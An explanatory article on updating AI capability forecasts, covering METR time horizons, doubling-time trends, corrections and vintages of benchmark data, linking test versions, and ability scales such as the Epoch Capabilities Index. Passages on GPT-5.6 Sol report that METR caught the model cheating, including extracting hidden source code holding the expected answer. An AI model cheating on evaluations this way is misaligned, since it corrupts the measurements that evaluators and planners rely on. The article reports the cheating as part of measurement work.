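# AI capability forecasts that update with new data, and their use in scenario planning

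## What it means for a capability forecast to update itself

A capability forecast is an estimate of how able AI systems will be at some future date, or of when they will first manage a given kind of task. Most forecasters publish an estimate once and don't update it. An adaptive forecasting tool is a model that its operators re-estimate by a stated procedure whenever new evidence arrives, and whose output is used in scenarios or plans. Meteorologists have worked this way for decades, rerunning their models several times a day on fresh observations. No standard tool of this kind exists for AI, though several organisations build parts of one. Officials and company strategists have reason to want a complete tool, because they must commit money and write rules before anyone knows how good the systems will be.

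### A January forecast and a March model

Suppose a planner at the end of January 2026 wants to forecast when an AI model will be able to complete a task of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. She uses the time horizons just published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, here 50%. The highest in METR's January table was 320 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Going from 320 minutes to 2,000 hours takes eight and a half doublings. At 131 days each, starting from the end of January, the forecast date is February 2029.

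Suppose a new model released at the end of March measures 12 hours, when her trend gave about 7 hours for the best model by then. This single result is compatible with dates almost two years apart, depending on which parts of her forecast she changes and by how much. If she attributes the whole surprise to measurement error, the date stays at February 2029. If she takes the model to be about three months ahead of schedule, with growth continuing at the old pace, the date moves to November 2028. If she draws a line from the January figure to the March one, she gets a doubling time of 50 days and a date of April 2027.

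April 2027 is the hardest of these to defend. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so a new reading of 12 hours (720 minutes) still falls within the older model's interval. With errors that wide, a slope through two points is mostly noise. A sensible planner shortens her estimated doubling time a little, brings the date forward by months and waits for the next model. The size of her adjustment depends on how noisy she thinks one measurement is and how readily she expects the growth rate itself to change, both of which she should have written down in January.

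In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so METR had little basis for putting an upper bound on the model's ability. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months might be real or a statistical artefact, and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

### Terms

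A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 100 programming problems scored by how many a model solves. Once every new model solves 98 of them, the score no longer distinguishes one new model from another. A capability scale avoids this problem by using each model's results on many tests to infer a single number for its ability, which is not observed directly. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B help place both on the same scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is one such scale.

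The time horizon is a rough measure of task difficulty, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

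A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor over equal periods of time, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. A quantity that starts at one hour and doubles every four months reaches eight hours after one year and 64 hours after two.

A forecaster's prior is what she believes before seeing a piece of evidence, and her posterior is what she believes afterward. Suppose the planner gave a 20% chance in January that progress had sped up, and suppose a result like the March one is three times as likely if it had as if it hadn't. Her posterior is then 43%. Evidence usually narrows a forecast as well as moving it, but it can also widen it. A reader asked the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, whether another year of data should shrink its uncertainty about when coding will be fully automated. The group replied that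 it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow, because if progress disappoints, the possible dates spread over more years.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which the field lacks, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND.

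"A 30% chance that a model manages 2,000-hour tasks before 2028" is a forecast, which can later be judged against what happened. A scenario is a course of events that a planner prepares for without claiming that it is likely, such as "It is mid-2027, one company has automated its coding, and its rivals are six months behind." Sarma and colleagues want planners to use AI forecasts mainly to choose and shape scenarios. They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a contingency long before they agree on its probability.

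### New data, new parameters, new structure

The AI Futures Project revises its dates every few months, and its revisions are the best public examples of what can change inside a forecast. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), three months after the previous forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030.

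Part of the shift came from putting new data into the same model. The forecasters added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and they switched to METR's new task suite. The data can change even without a new AI system. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. On 3 March METR also corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. A forecasting tool has to re-estimate from the whole data set each time, because it would miss revisions like these if it only added new rows to an old table.

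Other parts of the shift came from new values for the model's parameters, some of which can be checked against data much more directly than others. The two forecasters had put the current doubling time at 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut it to 4 and Lifland to 4.5, and readers can compare those figures with METR's table. Kokotajlo also changed the time horizon, at 80% reliability, that he thinks an Automated Coder needs. He cut it from three years to one because of how impressive he said Opus 4.6 was, a judgment that can't be read from any table. On a plain exponential with four-month doublings, that cut alone would bring the forecast forward by about six months, though the group's AI Futures Model is more complicated.

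A structural change alters which quantities the model contains and how they connect. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of anchoring the Automated Coder forecast. One uses revenue. The other, which the authors prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. They objected to the existing time horizon anchor because nobody knows which value corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite value does. The new anchors hardly changed their dates but made them somewhat more confident. A structural change can also have a larger effect. When the group rebuilt its April 2025 model later that year, the rebuild delayed its median date for full coding automation by three to five years, a bigger change than the new evidence had produced.

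It can be hard to tell which of these a surprise calls for. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that METR put the pace of AI progress at Anthropic at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they derived an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large at under 4%.

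They first treated the 1.7 figure as new data, leaving the model unchanged and keeping only the simulated futures that matched it. Among those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (roughly, the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human ones alone) was February 2027. They then checked whether the model's parameters or structure were faulty, but reached no firm conclusion. This second step was necessary because if a model gave the actual outcome only a 4% chance, the few simulated futures that match it may do so for the wrong reasons, and more filtering cannot fix that. However, 1.7 is an estimate based on another estimate, and the low end of METR's range would have been much closer to what the old model predicted.

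Once new data exist, software can update a forecast with almost no human help, but producing the data still takes people. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per AI model. In theory the computing should take a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the AI may have cheated, and human reviewers decide how to score them, which sometimes determines the result. In June METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated on the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs, so anyone who feeds a single number for this model into an automatic pipeline is also relying on a human judgment about cheating.

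Software can update some parameters automatically, but not all. It can re-estimate a doubling time by refitting the model to new data, but a person has to set the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, preferably as a range with a written reason. Software can also weigh models with different structures against one another once someone has written them down, but the forecasters still had to think of coding uplift themselves. In November, METR had language models try a related task, designing new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

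### From the record to the decision

Eight steps lie between a test result and a plan, and the planner's case passes through all of them.

| Step | What it yields | In the planner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Dated test results, including the data as they stood before each correction | 12 hours, end of March, with the version of the test |
| Scale | One comparable number for each AI model | The time horizon |
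| Trend | A current level and growth rate, each with a range | Doubling about every 131 days |
| Break test | A judgement on whether the growth rate has changed for good | Too early to say after one model |
| Milestone date | A spread of dates for a defined event | 2,000-hour tasks, around February 2029 |
| Score | The error of earlier forecasts | 7 hours expected, 12 measured |
| Scenario | A few worked-out futures | One in which the milestone comes in 2027 |
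| Decision | Actions, with triggers for reviewing them | Review the plan if the next model also beats the trend |

A trigger is an observable threshold that the planner sets in advance. An error near the top of the table affects every row below it. For example, METR's correction of 3 March changed the record, which also changed any doubling time or milestone date that someone had calculated from the old figures.

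Machine learning plays a smaller part in self-updating forecasts than the name may suggest. It can help with the scale by estimating each test's difficulty and each AI model's ability from many results at once. Few models take every test, and an algorithm can also estimate the missing scores from the others, provided nobody later mistakes these estimates for measurements. Language models can extract scores from announcements and papers for a person to check. They can also make forecasts, which need scoring just as human forecasts do. Language models did most of the drafting for the RAND scenario report, while Sarma and colleagues directed, checked and revised the work.

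Most of the remaining calculation is ordinary statistics. METR estimates a model's time horizon from a logistic curve, a standard S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. An exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis. METR re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 AI models for its January release, and a neural network could learn little that is reliable from so few data points.

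In late 2026 separate organisations do these jobs, and no single tool does them all. METR measures time horizons. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures from METR's analysis, and the AI Futures Project uses them to forecast dates. Developers also publish their own series. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports an estimated 46% success rate for its agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. RAND's researchers, who work on planning, call the forecasting infrastructure immature and ask for monitoring much more often than once a year.

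Gaps between the parts delay updates. The AI Futures Project had tentatively planned quarterly updates, but other publications delayed its second-quarter one until the middle of August. Since 8 May, METR's tracker has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. Much longer tasks arrived only on 20 November, with the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

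Some of the most informative evidence is never published. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A tool that runs on public data can use the headline estimate that the pace doubled, but its operators cannot check most of the observations behind it.

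## Building a dated record of AI progress

A capability forecast starts from a table of test results, with one result in each row. It is hard to keep track of what each number measured. For example, METR's January 2026 table gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes, but in August the question-and-answer section of METR's tracker still listed around 137 minutes for the same model. The lower figure matches METR's result on its old task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, and the higher one comes from the new suite, Time Horizon 1.1. A planner who entered both without labels would record a large improvement in a model that had not changed.

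### What one row must hold

Here is the January result for GPT-5 as a full row.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5, OpenAI |
| Release date | August 2025 |
| Test and version | METR Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
| Agent set-up | METR's own, run on the Inspect software |
| Inference budget | A token and time limit per run; amount missing |
| Scoring rule | Pass or fail; cheating counts as failure |
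| Result | 50% time horizon of 214 minutes (95% interval 117 to 480) |
| Source | METR, which did not develop the model |
| Date observed | 29 January 2026 |
| Later corrections | METR refitted its curves on 3 March 2026; see the newer row |

The inference budget is the amount of computing a model may use while working on a task. A model that runs out of tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes) fails tasks it might otherwise have finished.

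Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a test result as an equation, simplified here:

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the score and θ is the model's ability. The letters p, r and j stand for the prompting or agent set-up, the inference budget and the scoring procedure, and ε is random error. The function h differs between tests and between versions of the same test. A forecaster wants to know how θ changes over time but only sees Y. If two rows differ in set-up, budget, scoring or test version, the gap between their scores may reflect those differences as well as ability, and she can't separate the effects later unless someone recorded those details.

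A model's score on the same benchmark can vary widely with the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks its answers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites LLaMA 65B, an early language model from Meta, for which different harnesses led people to report both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. METR saw a similar but less clear effect when it moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The intervals around these figures overlap heavily, but a task-by-task comparison found that GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher on the old software.

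Batzner and colleagues offer a shared format that can be used for each row, and a public store of results that covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks when they wrote. Contributors state who ran the test (the developer, an outside party or the contributors themselves), because these parties have different incentives. They also state whether a higher score is better, since 0.31 is a good result on a test of toxic language but a poor one on most coding tests. The rule most worth copying is that contributors mark an unknown setting as missing instead of filling in the usual default.

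### Numbers that move while the AI stays the same

METR's correction of 3 March 2026 lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR (2026) explained the underlying mistake later that month. For each AI model, METR fits the chance of success p on a task that takes a human time t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software had penalized large values of β, which made all the curves slightly too flat.

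A flat curve inflates the time horizon of a strong model. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. If β is 1, its curve reaches 50% at 8 hours. If β is 0.8, the curve still passes through 80% at two hours but doesn't reach 50% until 11.3 hours. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve, so the penalty strongly influenced its shape there. For weak models, the mistake tended to make 50% time horizons too short instead.

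Claude Opus 4.6's corrected time horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes, but this estimate is still sensitive to choices that look minor. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) METR also tried counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. This overstates the model's performance, yet the estimate fell to 9 hours, because removing the odd failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. METR publishes its raw data, so a planner who stores the results for each task, and not just the 12-hour figure, can test choices like these herself.

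The scoring rule can matter even more. In June, METR (2026) reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had often caught cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. When METR excluded the attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours.

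From 11.3 to 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the 131-day pace. METR regards none of the three values as a robust measurement. It didn't think the model was far beyond its rivals, but it based this judgment on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The record should therefore include all three values, each with its scoring rule, along with METR's caveat. If the forecasting model requires a single value, 11.3 hours is at least based on the same rule as METR's other figures. But it would be circular to trust that value because METR thought the model was near the trend, and then count it as new evidence for the trend.

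### Keeping old versions of the data

A vintage is the data set as it stood on a given date, before later corrections. Economists keep vintages of GDP figures because statistical offices revise them for years. A capability record needs vintages for the same reason, and its operator can preserve them by never overwriting a row. Batzner and colleagues do not allow changes to an entry after accepting it, and handle errors through separate corrections and retractions. If every row and correction is dated, the operator can rebuild the table as it stood on any past day.

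Without dates, people accidentally mix old and revised estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, but later quotes METR's Joel Becker putting it at about 14.5 hours. METR added the model to its tracker on 20 February and made the correction eleven days later, so Becker was probably remembering the uncorrected figure.

Vintages matter most when someone tests how well a forecasting method would have worked in the past. One simple method starts from the latest leading model and extends its time horizon at the doubling time since 2023. At the end of December 2025, a forecaster had the version 1.0 data, which put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes and the doubling time at 165 days. She would have forecast about six and a half hours for a model released ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out at about that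 time, and its measured time horizon was 12 hours.

Now suppose a colleague tests the same method a few months later, using the version 1.1 figures of 320 minutes and 131 days. He gets a forecast of nearly eight hours, which is a noticeably smaller miss. The method hasn't improved, but the new figures reflect tasks that METR only added in January. A revision could also make a method look worse, but people usually revise data using what they have since learned, so a backtest on revised data relies partly on information that forecasters didn't have at the time.

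The forecaster also has to decide in advance which version of the outcome she will score her forecast against. Her December forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8 if she uses the corrected figure of 12 hours, and by a factor of 2.2 if she uses the uncorrected 14.5 hours.

### Linking an old test to a new one

When METR brought out version 1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on version 1.0. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been far behind the leaders when they came out. To use the old results alongside the new ones, a planner has to link the two versions, which means placing their results on a common scale by means of models that took both. The usual formula is a straight line:

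g(new) = a + b·g(old)

The analyst chooses the transformation g, which for time horizons is normally the logarithm. With base-2 logarithms and a slope b of 1, multiplying any old time horizon by 2^a converts it to the new one. If b is above 1, the gaps between weak and strong models are larger in the new version.

Costa fitted this line to seven systems measured on both versions and found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one (2.0 to 2.6 across the interval). Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by the slope gives 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR found on a slightly different set of models.

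The same fit to the seven such pairs in METR's January table gives a slope of about 1.26. Costa probably used values from after the March correction, which lowered the values for strong models relative to weak ones and would flatten the line. The January fit (a = −1.53, b = 1.26) converts Claude Sonnet 4.5's 122 minutes on the old version to roughly 150 on the new.

Seven pairs is a small sample, and they are unevenly spread. Five are models from 2025 with old time horizons of 56 minutes or more, and the other two are versions of GPT-4, at 5.4 and 8.5 minutes. Without the GPT-4 pairs, the January slope falls to 1.03, so nearly all the evidence for stretching comes from two old models. METR also had to run the new tasks for one of those two models on the old software, before the model was withdrawn.

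Another reason not to rely on those two comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon is in that flat range, where a small difference in ability can look like a large difference in minutes. For comparing only models from 2025 onward, multiplying the old values by about 1.2 fits the five recent pairs about as well as the line with the stretched scale.

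Costa calculated the statistical power of the link, which is the chance of detecting a real departure from a slope of 1. With seven shared systems, the chance reaches 80% only when the departure is about 25%. Detecting a departure of 10% would take about 31 shared systems for the METR link and about 23 for a similar link between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. These figures assume the same noise and spread of scores as in the existing data, and a tester who deliberately picks models from across the whole range could need fewer. METR had only 33 models on the old version, so it would have had to rerun nearly all of them, including some that are no longer publicly available. Whoever runs a test should therefore rerun a spread of old models on each new version while they are still available.

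The choice of g can matter as much as the number of systems. For six systems tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa got a slope of 1.31 from the raw scores, 1.98 from their logarithms, and 0.98 from their logits (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer). Depending on the transformation, an analyst could report that the new test stretches the scale or that it doesn't. The logit is a natural choice, though not the only one, for scores bounded between 0% and 100%. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer options than MMLU, so this comparison is close to combining different benchmarks, which the next section covers.

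METR changed its test again in November. It added more open-ended tasks as well as the much longer ones, according to Newsroom America. A planner should give the new figures their own version label and not append them to the January series until she has a way to link the two.

### Gaps in the public record

Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from a record of dated events, but the public data couldn't support the analysis he planned. He had hoped to relate training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system, to METR's 50% time horizon, but only seven systems had figures for both. He then published an audit of the record. The record has a cutoff of 12 August 2026 and contains 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 events, including model releases, test results and corrections.

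| | Both | Compute estimate only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 closed systems | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| 35 open-weight systems | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Developers of open-weight systems let anyone download the trained model. All 35 open-weight systems in the sample have a compute estimate, and none has a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026.

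Whether a system's training compute is public depends on who built it, how they released it and when, so these gaps aren't random. Frontier companies have mostly stopped publishing the figures, so the missing data is largely for the newest and most capable systems, which matter most to a forecaster. If she drops those systems, she fits her trend to older ones and then extends it to a period for which she has no compute data. Filling the gaps with estimates from open-weight systems assumes that closed developers turn compute into capability at the same rate, which outsiders can't check.

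A trend fitted to the seven remaining systems can look smooth and still mislead. Suppose training compute rose tenfold across them while the time horizon doubled three times, twice because of the compute and once because training methods improved over the same years. A forecaster who fits the trend to compute alone will attribute all three doublings to compute. If the next system again uses ten times as much compute but no better methods, the forecast will be twice too high. Costa likewise says that the data on his own seven systems can't separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, training data or inference effort. A trend over release dates, like the planner's, doesn't require the missing compute figures, but she can't use it to predict what happens if companies start buying fewer chips.

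The other weakness Costa found is dependence on one source. Of the 71 quantitative events he counted, mostly benchmark results, 52 (73.2%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. By a standard measure of concentration, the record is equivalent to one with 1.85 equally represented sources. The 73.2% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. Costa's record has METR results for 26 systems at both 50% and 80% reliability, which would account for all 52 events, so he seems to have counted each system twice. Counting each once would reduce METR's share to 58%. That is still a lot of weight on one set of tasks, and the March mistake affected METR's whole series at once. More METR results would not have protected a forecast against that mistake, but a second organisation's measurements of the same models might have.

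The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa describes his 62 systems as an audit sample, not a census. He picked many of them because his intended analysis needed them, and he lists four he knows he left out. His sample also makes the lack of overlap between compute and time-horizon data look more absolute than it is. He used only version 1.1 results, but METR's update log shows that METR added several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, in 2025 while version 1.0 was in use. A record that included those older results could have both figures for some open-weight systems, if the planner trusts the link between the versions.

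### Gathering the data with language models

Much of the data can be collected without a language model. If a tester publishes logs from a common harness, an ordinary program can convert them into rows. Batzner and colleagues provide such programs for three harnesses, including Inspect. Their software then checks that each row has the required fields in the right format and warns of duplicates.

Language models are more useful for papers, announcements and the long documents that companies publish with a new model. They can extract the model's name, the dates, the score with its interval, and any details of version, set-up and budget. The operator should have them copy out the passage behind each value, so that a reviewer can check it in seconds. The operator should also have them write "missing" when the text has no answer, because nobody will notice a guess later.

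Format checks won't catch a real number entered in the wrong row. A language model could extract either 12 or 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 from Lee's article, and both would pass. It could also mistake a model's 80% time horizon for its 50% horizon. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, so this mistake would understate the 50% horizon by about a factor of ten.

A person has to decide whether two results are comparable, which means checking whether they come from the same version of the test, whether the set-ups match, and whether the second report is a new measurement or a copy of the first. The same person should also rule on any case where cheating affects the score and approve every correction to an existing row in the record.

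Extracting the data twice, separately and preferably with different language models, will turn up many of the doubtful cases. When the two extractions disagree, the log should keep both values, both passages, the reviewer's decision and reason, and the date. Sometimes both values are right. Batzner and colleagues, for example, keep both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B as valid records and show the differing harnesses in the row. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a value is correct, because two language models can misread an ambiguous table in the same way.

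The operator should measure the error rate on her own documents. Someone should read a random sample of values from the sources without seeing what the software extracted, then compare the two. Even if 100 values contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. She should keep a separate rate for each field, because a language model that copies scores perfectly may still be poor at identifying test versions. Sampling is enough for old and mid-ranking models, where one wrong row hardly affects the trend. For each new leading model, a person should check every field, because a single wrong time horizon can move the forecast by months.

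## Putting different tests on one capability scale

The planner now has a table of dated results from many tests, but she can't draw one trend line through them. A score of 60% on one benchmark may take far more ability than 90% on another. She needs a scale that stays the same as tests are added and retired.

### Why one benchmark makes a short series

A benchmark stops distinguishing between AI models once they all score near the top. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares recent models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The top five coding models looked nearly equal on SWE-bench Verified, where their scores were within 1.3 percentage points of one another, but their GPQA Diamond scores spread over 9.1 points.

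Moving to a harder benchmark restores the differences between models' scores but starts a new series of scores. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) argued that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the AI systems of 2027, because nobody had yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge those systems. Even very hard tests soon become saturated. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 an AI model scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

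### Inferring ability from several tests at once

Educational testers have long had to compare students who sat different exams. Their method, item response theory, assumes that the chance of success depends on the gap between a person's ability and the difficulty of the question. For AI models the equation is the same:

P(success) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here σ is the logistic curve, θ is the AI model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a is a slope that sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The analyst estimates θ, a and b together from the scores.

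Suppose three AI models have taken two benchmarks, except that nobody ran model A on the new one.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not run |
| Model B | 95% | 27% |
| Model C | 98% | 50% |

If the analyst sets both slopes to 1 for simplicity, the gap between ability and difficulty is the logit of the score, which is 1.0 for 73%, 2.9 for 95% and −1.0 for 27%. Setting the old benchmark's difficulty at 0 gives A an ability of 1.0 and B an ability of 2.9. B's 27% on the new benchmark puts its ability 1.0 below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3.9. C scores 50% on the new benchmark, so its ability is also 3.9, and its 98% on the old benchmark gives the same value. A's ability is 2.9 below the new benchmark's difficulty, so the analyst can predict that A would score about 5% on it.

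Real scores never agree this neatly, so software adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. This process gives little weight to a saturated test. If C had scored 99% on the old benchmark instead of 98%, that result alone would imply an ability of 4.6 instead of 3.9, whereas one extra point on the new benchmark would raise the estimate by only 0.04. Near the ceiling, a single wrongly marked question can look like a large gain in ability. The old benchmark is still worth keeping because it is the only link between A and the others.

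Two benchmarks are far too few in practice. With the slopes left free, this example has seven parameters, two of which are set by convention. That leaves five unknowns to estimate from five scores, so the equation would fit almost any results perfectly, and the fit would be no evidence that the method works.

### Zero, unit and straight lines

If the analyst adds 100 to every ability and every difficulty, the gaps between them stay the same, and so do the predicted scores. The predictions also stay the same if she doubles the abilities and difficulties and halves the slopes. She can therefore choose the scale's zero and unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

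The shape of the curve is also a choice, though a less obvious one. With a logistic curve, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor. But we could replace each ability θ with 2 to the power θ and redraw the curve to match, without changing any predicted score. Three models released a year apart, with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the first scale, would have abilities of 2, 4 and 8 on the second. Benchmark results can't show whether ability is rising by a constant amount each year or doubling, because both scales predict the same scores.

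The claim that AI ability is rising in a straight line therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. The order of the models and a predicted score on a named test are the same whichever scale is used, so the planner should use these when she tells others what her trend implies.

### The Rosetta Stone fit and the Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The researchers work at Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study. They treated each benchmark as a single item with one difficulty and one slope, and kept only AI models with results on at least four benchmarks. That gives about five scores for each unknown. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Their software also penalizes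 large parameter values. METR's March mistake came from a similar penalty, so anyone who copies the method should check how much the results change without it.

On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues left release dates and computing power out of the fit, so the steady rise does not come from an assumed trend over time, though it is a straight line only on a logistic scale.

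They extended the line by three years, which gave an ability of around 4.4 in October 2028. Since almost nobody has a feel for such units, they also related ability C to METR's 50% time horizons, in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

They fitted this formula on about 60% of the AI models that had both an ability score and a time horizon, then tested it on the rest, where ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 180 minutes, between METR's old figure of 137 and its new one of 214. It also implies that when ability rises by 0.55 units a year, the time horizon doubles about every four months, though the main text of the paper says around five.

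Ho and colleagues project a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They seem to have counted round-the-clock weeks of 168 hours, because the formula converts 4.4 units to about 1,900 hours and 4.5 units to about 2,800, and the second figure is roughly 17 such weeks. In 40-hour weeks, 17 weeks would be only 680 hours. If so, their projection is closer to a working year or more of human labour, near the planner's 2,000-hour milestone, which her own trend put in February 2029. The conversion also magnifies small differences, since a tenth of a unit changes the result by almost half.

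Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index the same way, but with data it keeps updating and a zero and unit that make scores easier to read. Its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give GPT-4 125.8 points, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Based on the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales, one Rosetta Stone unit equals roughly 23 index points. At 0.55 units a year, scores should have risen about 14 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. They rose 17, at the top of the range Ho and colleagues gave.

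The 167 points date from September. In December, thezvi's *AI #197* named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. A record of the index also needs to include the date of the fit, because new scores can shift the estimates for old models. For example, Epoch AI's tables put OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one.

Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. When hardly any AI model scores well on a benchmark, most results lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where hard and impossible benchmarks produce similar scores. Ho and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. If the scale suggests that models will do well on such a benchmark in three years, planners should therefore treat that date as probably too late.

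A single score also can't show what an AI model is good at. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. In a single-author preprint, Amin also found that Anthropic's models are stronger at coding than their science scores would suggest. Across the preprint's 34 models, coding and science scores have a correlation of 0.72, so either one accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. A model's usefulness can also differ from its test performance. Thezvi thought GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5.

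### Human time as the measure of difficulty

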